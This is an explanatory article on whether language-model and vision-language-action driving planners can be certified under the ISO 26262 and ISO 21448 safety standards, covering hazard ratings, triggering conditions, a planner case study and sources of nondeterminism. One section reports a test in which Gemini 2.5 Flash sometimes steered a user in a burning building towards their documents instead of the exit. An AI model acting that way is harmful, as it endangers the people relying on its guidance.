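# Certifying language-model planners under functional safety and SOTIF standards

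## Language-model planners and the safety standards that apply to them

A language-model planner is a component in which a language model, or a model built on one, chooses a machine's next manoeuvre, task step or trajectory. Language models are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next item in a sequence, and vision-language models (VLMs) also take images as input. Developers of cars, trucks and robots have begun to use these models as planners because they bring general knowledge that nobody has managed to write down as driving rules, for example that cones across a lane imply a detour or that a worker waving from the roadside may be granting right of way.

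Two main standards apply when judging whether a road vehicle with a language-model planner is safe enough. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which concerns faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that behave dangerously even when they work as built. Both standards predate the use of language models in driving, and most of the practice around ISO 21448 developed around perception, meaning whether cameras, radars and lidars detect what is there.

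### How a language model comes to choose a manoeuvre

A conventional automated vehicle works in stages. Perception software finds and classifies objects, prediction software estimates where they will go, a planner decides what the vehicle should do, and a controller turns the decision into steering, throttle and brake commands. A language model can take over the planner's stage alone or absorb the earlier stages as well. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, write the general form as

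a_t = H(F(x)),

where x stands for the inputs (camera images, a navigation instruction, the vehicle's own speed), F for the vision-language model that fuses them, and H for the part that converts the result into an action a at time t. They sort existing designs by whether one model does everything or two share the work. For safety purposes it helps to look instead at what leaves the language model, and at what stands between that output and the wheels.

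In its smallest role, the language model only picks a manoeuvre from a short vocabulary, such as "stop" or "change lane", and conventional software does the rest. DriveMLM, an early system that Hu and colleagues describe, matches the model's choice to the behavioural states of an existing driving program, which works out the control commands. The model therefore cannot send the vehicle along an impossible curve by writing bad coordinates, but the vehicle may well accurately execute a lane change that it should not have begun.

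In a second design, a slow model guides a fast one. Ganguli, in *How SuperDrive's Vision-Language Model Tackles the Unexpected*, describes the version built by PlusAI, a developer of self-driving trucks. A VLM named Reasoning processes camera images and suggests a high-level plan, such as slowing down, shifting lanes or proceeding with caution, but has no access to the controls. A faster model named Reflex proposes how to carry out the plan, and a further layer, Guardrails, checks the proposal before the truck acts on it. Reasoning runs at one to two frames per second, so a truck at 100 km/h travels roughly 14 to 28 metres between frames. PlusAI accepts that delay because Reflex handles urgent decisions and because the sensors reach up to a kilometre ahead, which often leaves tens of seconds to interpret a scene. Other developers have the language model give the fast component more detailed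 output. In DriveVLM, it supplies a few coarse waypoints, which a conventional planner refines into a path.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes furthest, since it outputs the trajectory itself. It can write coordinates as text, choose from a codebook of short movements, compute the numbers directly, or use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path. According to Hu and colleagues, coordinates written as text are easy to read but can be imprecise, and in extreme cases the trajectory collapses. They find that numerical outputs suit the controller better but are somewhat harder to read.

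NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a current example. The model has two billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and takes surround-camera video, the vehicle's recent motion and navigation text as input. A diffusion component produces the trajectory. The model also writes a reasoning trace, a causal explanation of its driving, but only when the situation calls for one, which saves computation on routine stretches. It takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to trajectory on NVIDIA's vehicle computer, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about five metres.

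### What is on the road in 2026

The largest deployments in private cars are in China. XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation VLA on 22 September 2026, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). The system retains 30 seconds of road history and predicts the movements of surrounding traffic up to six seconds ahead. A compressed version for cheaper computers has entered mass production, and XPeng's chairman, He Xiaopeng, ranked this version among the best Chinese Level 2 systems. On the industry's scale, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the human driver watches the road and must step in when needed. A Level 4 system does all of this itself, including recovering when something goes wrong, within a limited set of conditions. Li Auto, also Chinese, sells cars with its own driving model, Mach VLA, and quotes a response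 time of 0.28 seconds, as the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 reported in *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026).

The most important Level 4 case is Waymo, the robotaxi company. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model with a fast component, which fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and a VLM for what the company calls complex semantic reasoning. A Waymo diagram shows both feeding a decoder that outputs driving actions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives the example of a police officer directing traffic by hand at a collision site, where the vehicle has to interpret the gestures in context. The company has also added a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth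 Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, urged caution because even the best models still hallucinate, meaning that they produce confident falsehoods, and a moving vehicle cannot discard a bad answer and try again.

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles reflect the performance of the whole system, including the fast component and the checking layer. They are strong evidence about the service but much weaker evidence about the VLM inside it, because the VLM's contribution probably mattered on only a small fraction of those miles, and the fleet total does not show which ones.

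PlusAI is aiming for commercial operation in 2027. In December, NVIDIA (2026) also published a way to apply Alpamayo to robot navigation. General-purpose models with no special training for driving are far behind. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them command the steering and speed of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones, at no more than 3.5 metres per second and with a safety driver aboard. Each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second, Claude Fable 5.1 got 45 per cent of the way on its third, and the other two never passed the first corner. Some failures were perception errors, such as misreading which side of a line of cones the lane was on. Others came after perception, when a model acted on an outdated image or committed to a plan too early.

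### Functional safety and the integrity levels

The functional safety standards derive from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electrical, electronic and programmable systems. Process plants and machinery have their own versions, and the version for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Civil aviation developed its software rules separately. ISO 26262 defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Under this definition, the danger comes from a system departing from its specified behaviour.

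Such departures have two kinds of cause. A random hardware fault arises from physical wear or chance, as when a solder joint cracks or a memory cell flips. Engineers can't predict when one will occur in a given unit, but they can predict the rate over many units, so they set a limit on that rate and build in redundancy and self-checks. A systematic fault is a mistake in a requirement, a design or a program. Every copy of the product contains it, and the same conditions expose it each time. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. Developers address them with traceable requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests that exercise every branch.

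The discipline required depends on the risk. ISO 26262 prescribes a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers list what the vehicle could do wrong and rate each hazardous event on three scales. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) sets out these scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain. Exposure, the likelihood of being in a situation where the event would be dangerous, runs from E1, very low, to E4, high. Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible for the people involved to control. Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A up to D, or the label QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary good practice is enough.

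Suppose the steering turns sharply at motorway speed without any command from the driver. The likely result is a crash that occupants may not survive, so severity is S3. Most cars are routinely driven on motorways, so exposure is E4. The driver has almost no time to counter the movement, so controllability is C3. This is the only combination in the table that gives ASIL D. As long as no rating is zero, the sum of the three class numbers determines the level: 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. If drivers could normally correct the swerve (C2), the level would fall to ASIL C.

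Engineers then write a safety goal for the hazard, here something like "the vehicle shall not steer without a valid command", and every component that could violate the goal inherits its ASIL. For ASIL D, the hardware target is fewer than one dangerous random failure per hundred million hours of operation. Software has no numerical target, so its developers must follow the strictest set of development methods instead.

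Automation complicates the controllability rating. A driver with hands on the wheel can rescue many situations, and the ratings take that into account in the vehicle's favour. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chipmaker Qualcomm, analysed what happens if a Level 2 hands-off driving feature switches on where it should not. In their HARA, they rated the hazard QM because the driver remains responsible. They also rated it S2 and C2, which means severe injuries and a situation that people can normally, though not always, control. By the sum above, S2 and C2 yield QM only where exposure is E2 or lower, so the label depends on how rare the situation is as well as on the driver. Their main point still holds, however, because QM concerns malfunctions, and a component with that label can still contribute to a crash in which nothing has malfunctioned.

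### Why SOTIF was added

Li Auto's chief executive, Li Xiang, made a harsher version of the complaint at a product launch in June 2026, arguing that functional safety puts exemption from liability first, whereas a truly intelligent car must put protecting people first. That is unfair to ISO 26262, whose definition of functional safety concerns risk, not blame. But a car could comply fully with the standard and still drive into a scene that its software has misinterpreted with high confidence.

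The introduction to ISO 21448 also describes this gap (ISO, 2022). The ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and addresses deviations from it. That assumption fails once a vehicle relies on sensors and complex algorithms to build its picture of the world. The introduction gives three example causes: a function may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, it may lack robustness to varied inputs or conditions, or its decision-making algorithm may behave unexpectedly. It adds that all three are particularly relevant to machine learning. SOTIF is therefore defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, when developers left something out or got it wrong, or in performance, when the technology cannot do what the task demands. ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies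 could be regarded as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the measures against them differ.

ISO 21448 describes the path to harm as a chain. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead.

1. A triggering condition occurs in the scenario. Here it is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its position on a bend.
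2. The condition activates a functional insufficiency, in this case the limited accuracy of the classifier.
3. The affected element produces a wrong output, which the standard terms an output insufficiency. Alone or together with others, it leads to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle: the car brakes hard on an open road.
4. The behaviour becomes a hazardous event if the scenario also contains someone it can hurt, such as a driver following closely.
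5. Harm follows if nobody brings the event under control in time.

Nothing in the chain has broken. A technician who examined the car afterwards would find every part within its specification.

ISO 21448 then sorts scenarios along two lines, by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and by whether the developer knows about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the system copes, and the developer has shown it | Area 2: the developer has found the problem and must evaluate and reduce it |
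| Unknown | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the problem exists and nobody has found it yet |

The work consists largely of shrinking the two hazardous areas, as summarised by Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Developers evaluate each known hazardous scenario explicitly and change the function until the scenario's probability is acceptable, for instance by using a better sensor or lowering the permitted speed. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they need enough real or simulated driving, over a representative enough range of situations, to argue statistically that those still undiscovered are rare. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it and indicates little about the risk, because one common and deadly scenario outweighs a thousand rare ones that cause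 only minor damage.

Under the standard, developers specify the function, identify its hazards and set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of remaining risk they will tolerate, such as one accident per so many kilometres. They search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, modify the function, and define a test strategy with validation targets, which are measurable results that would show that the criterion is met. They evaluate the known scenarios and then the unknown ones, decide whether to release the function, and keep monitoring vehicles in the field, because traffic rules change and new triggering conditions appear. They do all of this for a particular operational design domain (ODD), the specified conditions under which the system may operate, such as divided motorways in daylight. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles and ISO/IEC TR 5469 for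 AI in functional safety generally, supplement the two standards.

### Safety cases, compliance, certification and approval

Developers commonly gather the results of this work in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim might be that a certain truck is acceptably safe without a driver on a certain motorway in dry weather. Narrower claims about the brakes, the detection of stopped vehicles or the response to road works support it, and these are supported in turn by evidence such as hazard analyses, test results and field data. Because the top claim covers only the stated use, the same evidence does not give the truck a safety case for a city centre.

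Such a case can also support compliance, certification and legal approval, which people often confuse. Compliance means that a product, or the process behind it, meets the requirements of a standard. For ISO 21448, as Reichenbächer and colleagues note, this means achieving the objectives stated in the clauses and documenting the proof in the prescribed work products. A manufacturer can declare its own compliance. For certification, an outside assessor, typically a technical inspection company, examines the evidence and issues a certificate for a defined scope. That scope may be a single chip, a software tool or a development process, and is often much narrower than the vehicle. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Legal approval is either a decision by the state or a duty under its law. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold, whereas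 in the United States manufacturers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards. Approval can draw on a standard or a certificate, but neither is enough by itself to allow a vehicle on the road.

All three depend on developers being able to state what the system should do, list the conditions that might defeat it, and produce repeatable evidence. ISO 21448 defines the intended functionality as the "specified functionality". A language-model planner makes each of these harder. Ganguli presents the ability to handle scenes the model was not trained for as the reason to install one, and a developer who could specify the right response to every odd arrangement of cones would have little need of it. The same breadth makes the list of triggering conditions hard to complete, since a condition may depend on what a gesture means in context rather than on glare or rain.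 If a planner can return different decisions for the same input, a passed test is also weaker evidence of how it will behave on the next drive. The question is whether the concepts of the two standards still work for such a planner, and which of them need a different meaning or a different kind of evidence before anyone can certify it.

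## Is a misjudged situation a functional insufficiency?

A planner that misreads a scene has not malfunctioned, so unless the misreading is a functional insufficiency, neither of the two main standards covers it.

ISO defines both kinds of insufficiency, of specification and of performance, by their contribution to hazardous behaviour. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour once a triggering condition activates it. One of ISO's examples is an adaptive cruise control that drives too close to the car ahead because its specification of the following distance is incomplete. A performance insufficiency is a limitation of technical capability that contributes in the same way, such as a sensor whose range is too short or a computer that is too slow.

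ISO defines the first kind broadly. It counts requirements that engineers derive later, during safety analyses, as part of the specification, even if their company doesn't call them that. For a trained model, these can include requirements on the training data. An insufficiency of either kind can be in the behaviour of the whole vehicle or in a single element, such as the planner. But a weakness qualifies only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour, and until someone has established that it can, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency.

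### A police officer at a red light

Suppose a car is waiting at a red light while a police officer in the junction beckons the crossing traffic through. The car's perception software correctly detects the red light, the officer, the moving arm and every crossing vehicle. The planner wrongly classifies the gesture as directed at the car, gives it priority over the red light, and steers the car out into the traffic.

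The example is invented, but the mistake is plausible. In most countries an officer's signals take precedence over traffic lights, so a good planner must be able to drive through a red light when an officer directs it to. In the example, the planner applies this correct rule to a signal meant for someone else.

Which kind of insufficiency this is depends on facts that nobody could read off the crash scene.

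| What investigators find | Kind of insufficiency | Obvious remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's requirements tell it to follow an officer's hand signals and omit the condition that the signals be for this car | Specification, at vehicle level | Rewrite the requirement |
| The vehicle's requirements are right, but nobody asked for training scenes in which an officer signals to other drivers | Specification, at the level of the planner | Collect and label such scenes |
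| Requirements and training data both cover the case, and the model still confuses the addressee | Performance, at the level of the planner | Improve the model, add a separate check, or keep the car away from junctions under police control |

The last two rows are hard to tell apart in practice, because missing data is the usual explanation for a trained model's weak performance. A reasoning trace might help to separate them, if it could be trusted. The boundary with functional safety is clearer. If a programming error had delivered the officer's gesture to the planner two seconds late, the same lurch into traffic would have resulted from a fault, and ISO 26262 would apply.

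### The argument that it counts

Planning is within the scope of ISO 21448. The standard is built on a model of sensing, planning and acting, has separate clauses on analysing and verifying planning algorithms, and explicitly covers functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms. Its scope statement refers to functions for which "proper situational awareness is essential to safety", and ISO defines situational awareness as understanding of the situation, which is more than a correct list of objects. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, also takes ISO 21448 to address hazardous behaviour caused by perception and decision-making modules.

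A published case is also very similar to the officer's. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) show an automated car turning right at a T-junction. It detects and tracks a pedestrian correctly but fails to predict that the pedestrian means to cross, and the human driver takes over. They class this failure as a functional insufficiency without further argument. Their inventory of such failures, compiled from road-test videos, has separate categories for motion plans, traffic rules and errors in the car's model of its surroundings.

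The second premise is that the behaviour departs from what the developer intended. The argument needs this premise only to help decide which row of the table applies, because ISO's definition of a functional insufficiency refers to hazardous behaviour and does not mention intention. ISO treats intended behaviour as whatever the developer regards as nominal, taking into account the technology's inherent limits. A developer might therefore claim that a car that drove into crossing traffic behaved as intended, because misreading gestures now and then is an inherent limit of language models. Even if the car did behave as intended, that would not rule out a functional insufficiency.

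A functional insufficiency needs a triggering condition. At the junction, that condition is the officer's presence, because without the officer the car waits for green. The crossing vehicles make the behaviour dangerous. These two points meet the definition, which does not require a missed or misclassified object.

### Why people take it for a perception standard

The belief that ISO 21448 covers only perception is therefore wrong, but the standard's examples explain it. The example under "triggering condition" is a braking system that misidentifies a road sign, and the one under "functional insufficiency" combines a faulty sensing element with a camera that fails to detect an inattentive driver. The space given to each topic does not explain the belief. According to the contents list of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the clause on finding insufficiencies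 in planning algorithms takes up less than a page, but the one on sensors and actuators is hardly longer.

Practice has followed the examples in ISO 21448. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) found few earlier case studies. One, on adaptive cruise control, covered only sensing, and another, on lane keeping, did not focus on planning. Work on language-model planners has begun. For instance, *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) applies ISO 21448 to a vision-language-action (VLA) model. ISO lists the standard as due for revision, so its balance of examples may change.

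### A circle in the definitions

The argument above relies on the term "hazardous behaviour". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines this term, although hazard, triggering condition and both kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448 all depend on it. The diagrams in ISO 21448 present hazardous behaviour as what results when a triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. This is circular, because a functional insufficiency is itself understood as something that contributes to hazardous behaviour.

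The circularity matters little when a sensor misses a pedestrian, because everyone agrees on what went wrong. The officer case is more open to dispute. One engineer may argue that pulling out was hazardous, so the planner must have an insufficiency. Another may answer that the planner followed its specification, so it had no insufficiency and did nothing hazardous in the standard's sense. The definitions as written don't determine which engineer is right.

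Putze and colleagues propose to remove the circularity by starting from harm, which ISO 26262 defines as physical injury or damage to people's health. A hazard is then a potential source of harm, as in ISO's general guide for writers of safety standards, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. The definitions of triggering conditions and insufficiencies build on these terms. Under these definitions the second engineer is wrong, because driving into crossing traffic can injure people regardless of what the specification contained. In one of their examples, which concerns planning, ice plates fall from a truck and the car behind swerves into the next lane because its evasive manoeuvre was badly specified.

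They also warn that, even with the repair, society's demands, the engineers' intentions and the written specification can all differ, although ISO treats the last two as the same. For example, other road users expect a car to notice whom an officer is waving at, and its engineers surely wanted that too, but the specification may contain only an instruction to obey police signals.

Even after the repair, nearly all dangerous driving can be attributed to a functional insufficiency, leaving aside faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. If the planner broke its specification, it has a performance insufficiency, and if it met the specification but still endangered someone, the specification was insufficient. Engineers therefore learn nothing new about the officer case from the label alone. The label becomes useful when they can locate the particular insufficiency, identify the condition that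 activates it, and make a change that removes it.

### A planner for which the analysis worked

Conrad and Schildbach did this, at least on paper, for a planner of an older kind. Their subject was model predictive control (MPC), in which the planner repeatedly solves an optimisation problem over the next few seconds. In simplified form:

minimise Σ ℓ(x_t, u_t), subject to x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), x_t ∈ X_t and x_N ∈ X_f

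Here x_t is the vehicle's state (position, heading, speed) at step t, u_t is the steering and drive torque, and f is a model of how the vehicle moves. The cost ℓ falls with progress and rises with distance from the lane centre, closeness to obstacles and harsh inputs. X_t contains the states that avoid collisions, obey traffic rules and keep the ride comfortable, and X_f contains safe final states such as standstill. The planner computes a plan for the next six seconds, in 120 steps of 50 milliseconds, and then starts again with fresh data.

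The two authors worked through analysis methods that ISO 21448 recommends, including a review of the operating conditions, of the algorithm's outputs and of extreme parameter values. Their list runs to 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. One entry shows how well the concept can fit a planner. Parts of the German motorway network have no speed limit. If a stationary queue lies just beyond the six-second horizon and the car is going too fast, the planner sees the queue too late to stop. The insufficiency is the length of the horizon, the triggering condition is the queue, and the remedy is a speed limit that follows from the planner's own parameters:

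v_max = N · |a| · t_s

where N is the number of steps, t_s the length of a step and a the deceleration that the road surface allows. With braking at 10 m/s², the limit is 60 m/s, or 216 km/h, and nobody would notice it. On the most slippery surface in the original operating conditions, with a friction coefficient of 0.15, the car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s² and the limit drops to some 32 km/h. The authors accordingly cap the speed and also propose to exclude temperatures below 4°C.

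Several features of the planner made this possible. It had written requirements that a test can check: deliver a trajectory within 30 milliseconds, keep acceleration between −10 and +3 m/s², stay on the road, and avoid collisions. Its optimisation program also reports failures, returning a flag that shows whether it found an optimal solution, found an acceptable one, proved that none exists, or failed to find any. The relevant conditions were mostly physical quantities with known extremes, so the proposed simulations could combine them in pairs, such as the strongest permitted side wind on the steepest permitted bank. Until those simulations are run, many of the listed conditions remain "potential".

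The most important feature of Conrad and Schildbach's study was its assumption that all inputs are correct and up to date, including a reliable six-second prediction of what other road users will do. They mostly assigned situations that need interpretation to systems outside the planner. For example, drivers in a German motorway traffic jam must leave a free lane between them for ambulances. The planner does not recognise this situation, so the study requires the surrounding system to detect it and switch the planner into a "rescue alley" mode. The surrounding system must also detect wrong-way drivers and hand those cases to a separate emergency planner. For merging lanes where nobody clearly has right of way, Conrad and Schildbach point to research on planners that model interaction with other drivers, and leave the problem open.

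The study is good evidence that ISO's concept works for planning but poor evidence that it works for judgement, because its authors had removed judgement from the planner before they analysed it. In a car with a language-model planner, the requirement "detect that this traffic jam needs a rescue alley" would naturally fall to the planner.

### Writing down good judgement

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, explain why such a requirement is hard to turn into a test. ISO 26262 defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the true, specified or theoretically correct one. Engineers can check perception against the truth, such as whether a pedestrian was there. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that planning has no equivalent truth, and that engineers can only assess a planned action for its quality or its distance from a desired policy.

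The desired policy for the whole vehicle at the red light is easy to state. The car must not enter the junction unless an officer directs it to. A hazard analysis can list entering on red as an unsafe action without identifying why the planner chose it. A specification of the planner, however, would have to define when a gesture is directed at this car, in terms an engineer can check, and developers cannot write that kind of rule.

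The argument that a misjudgement counts as a functional insufficiency holds despite this objection. ISO accepts insufficiencies at vehicle level, where the policy is clear enough, and an incomplete specification is one of the two kinds. But the developer is left without a way to decide whether the planner by itself is good enough. According to Werling and colleagues, ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level risk target down into performance figures for components but is vague about how. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, make a similar complaint and add that the difficulty does not depend on how the system is built. Any vehicle in open traffic, whether it runs on hand-written rules or a trained network, will meet situations its developers did not foresee.

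Nolte and colleagues also show a partial solution. In their hypothetical case, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars and the automated vehicle is going too fast to stop. They trace the failure to a specification that omitted hidden areas where people might be standing. They then derive a requirement that the vehicle respond to hidden pedestrians, and from that a requirement that training scenes include labelled hidden areas. Engineers could handle the officer's gestures similarly by having people label whom each gesture was for in thousands of recorded scenes. Most observers would probably agree on most scenes, even though none of them could write the rule. The specification would then consist largely of examples. It would be weaker than an acceleration limit, because someone would still have to argue that the examples cover enough kinds of officer, junction and gesture, but it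 would give testers something to compare the planner with.

A student project at Carnegie Mellon University found a real omission of this sort in RAP (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a planner that goes directly from camera images to a trajectory. RAP is not a language model. An image encoder turns pictures into numerical features, a small network adapts those features, and a decoder produces the path. The students edited speed-limit, school-zone and stop signs into camera images and compared the planned paths with and without them. The paths hardly changed, and the small differences were statistically indistinguishable from those that a sign unrelated to traffic produced.

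They then asked whether the encoder had missed the signs. Its features looked visibly different with a sign in the picture, so they concluded that the encoder registers signs but the planner doesn't use them. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence allows, because a change in the features shows only that the added object affected them, as almost any object would, not that the encoder identified a stop sign. The cause they propose is still convincing. Feng and colleagues train RAP partly on simplified drawings of traffic scenes, with lanes as lines and cars, pedestrians, cones and traffic lights as boxes. The drawings contain construction signs but no stop or speed-limit signs, and the training pulls the features of real photographs towards those of the matching drawings.

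In ISO's terms, the requirements on the training material were incomplete, and the remedy is to draw the signs. The same project found a gap in braking that looks more like a limit of performance. With a pedestrian edited into its path, RAP planned a stop in 49 per cent of scenes at 3 m/s and in 8 per cent at 7.5 m/s. When the students changed the model's input to show the car already braking at 2 m/s², it planned a stop in 97 per cent of scenes at 3 m/s, so it was able to plan one. None of the 103,173 training scenes they examined contained hard braking. All of these tests used edited pictures and compared only planned paths, which no car drove.

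The project shows that engineers can trace a failure that arises after perception to a particular insufficiency in a trained planner. This was easier because the training material was simple enough to inspect and a stop sign means the same thing at every junction. A general-purpose language model has learned from far more text and images than anyone could inspect, and the meaning of an officer's gesture depends on which way the officer is facing.

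### When the triggering condition is a meaning

Developers usually look for triggering conditions, the conditions that activate an insufficiency, among things they can measure or map, such as rain, low sun or a narrow gap. For example, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a method that uses language models to find the "environmental, geometric, or infrastructure states" behind a failure and rebuilds them in a simulator. A scenario counts as a triggering condition if running it drives a safety measure below zero at any moment. The scenario with the officer would qualify, because the car's safety margin collapses whatever the reason. However, the method stores scenes as spatial layouts, which can record where the officer stands and how the arm is bent, but not whom the gesture is for.

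ISO's definitions of scenario and scene cover more than this practice does, since they include actions, goals and values, and the relationships among the people and things present. "The officer is signalling to someone else" is such a relationship. There are surely measurable signs of it, such as where the officer is looking and which cars have just moved off, but no single sign is conclusive, and the same arm movement can mean "come" in one scene and "keep going" in another.

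In an example from Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), the trigger is a piece of information and nothing physical changes. Their paper, *Before We Trust Them*, tests language models on decisions that a navigating robot might face. In one task, the model reads that a building is on fire and chooses among four directions, one of which leads to the exit. All five models chose correctly in all 100 runs. The harder version adds that the user's important thesis materials are elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose the exit in only 67 of 100 runs. In 32 it sent the user towards the documents, and in one to a server room that the description had never mentioned. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, still scored 100 per cent, as did GPT-5.

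The fire and the exit are the same in both versions, and the text states every relevant fact, so the failure cannot be one of perception. Recognising it as a failure didn't require a detailed specification either, since nobody disputes that a person should leave a burning building before fetching papers. The questions were multiple-choice and in text, the 100 runs repeated one prompt instead of sampling different fires, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are no guide to how current models would perform. Still, the results show that a competing goal can be a triggering condition, and that testers can find it by changing only one sentence. The equivalent test for the officer would be to stage the same junction many times and vary only the person being waved at. Testers would learn whether that distinction makes the planner fail, but not how many other distinctions of the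 kind exist, because meanings, unlike wind speeds, don't form a range that can be tested from end to end.

The fall from 100 to 67 per cent also means that such an analysis can become invalid when the model is replaced. On the two harder route-finding maps in the same study, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 93 and 73 per cent of runs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in none. A developer who had analysed the older model would have recorded trouble with complicated maps and none with the thesis papers. Both findings would have been wrong after the upgrade. A developer who replaces the model inside a planner therefore has to repeat the search for triggering conditions, including in situations that the old model handled without error.

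## What nondeterminism means for safety engineering

In the burning-building test, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different answers to the same question on different runs. Engineers call this nondeterminism, but in practice they use the word for four kinds of variation with different causes and remedies. Two of these, input sensitivity and version change, are not nondeterminism in the strict sense, because the input or the model has changed, but they weaken a test result in much the same way.

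| Source of variation | What changes the output | How to remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | A random draw among possible outputs | Fix the random numbers, or always take the most probable output | Almost no computation, but no choice among alternatives |
| Numerical variation | Rounding that differs with hardware and workload | Fix the hardware, the software and the order of calculation | 4 to 17 per cent slower output in a recent server system, more in others |
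| Input sensitivity | A small difference in the scene or the wording | No setting removes it, though training can reduce it | More data and more testing |
| Version change | New weights or new software around them | Freeze the version | No improvements or corrections in the meantime |

### Random sampling

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. If the planner produces its trajectory by diffusion, engineers must also fix the starting noise, which is another source of randomness.

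Wang, Guo and Shi (2026), in *AlpaSafe*, measured the effect of nondeterminism on Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's ten-billion-parameter driving model. They took 1,575 moments from 525 simulated scenes, drew eight trajectories at each moment and ran all 12,600 in the simulator. Of these, 289 ended in a collision that was the car's fault and 496 ended off the road. In two hand-picked examples, seven of the eight draws ended badly at one moment and only one did at another, but the typical spread was smaller. On the simulator's score from 0 to 1, the standard deviation averaged 0.075 among draws at the same moment and was 0.243 between moments, so the situation mattered about three times as much as the draw.

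Sampling lets a system compare several possible outputs before it acts, which a planner that produces a single fixed output cannot do. When Wang and colleagues added a small model to choose among eight sampled trajectories, the share of decisions ending in a collision or off the road fell from 6.41 to 4.93 per cent.

The same randomness affects comparisons between robot models. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which a robot model, GR00T-N1.5, repeatedly attempted identical scenes with fresh diffusion noise. Its average success rate still varied by 2 to 3 per cent between repetitions of the whole experiment, which is as large as some of the improvements claimed for new models.

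### Rounding and server load

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in theory it should not. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

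Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of this variation to server load. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. When the company asked a large Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, it got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", so outputs can differ in wording without differing in substance. With software that kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

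Deterministic inference has since become faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, made output independent of the batch at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular server programs. Under the standard settings of one of those programs, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the built-in deterministic modes on Google's small Gemma 3 model and found mismatches in every configuration. Their own server software, which comes with a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

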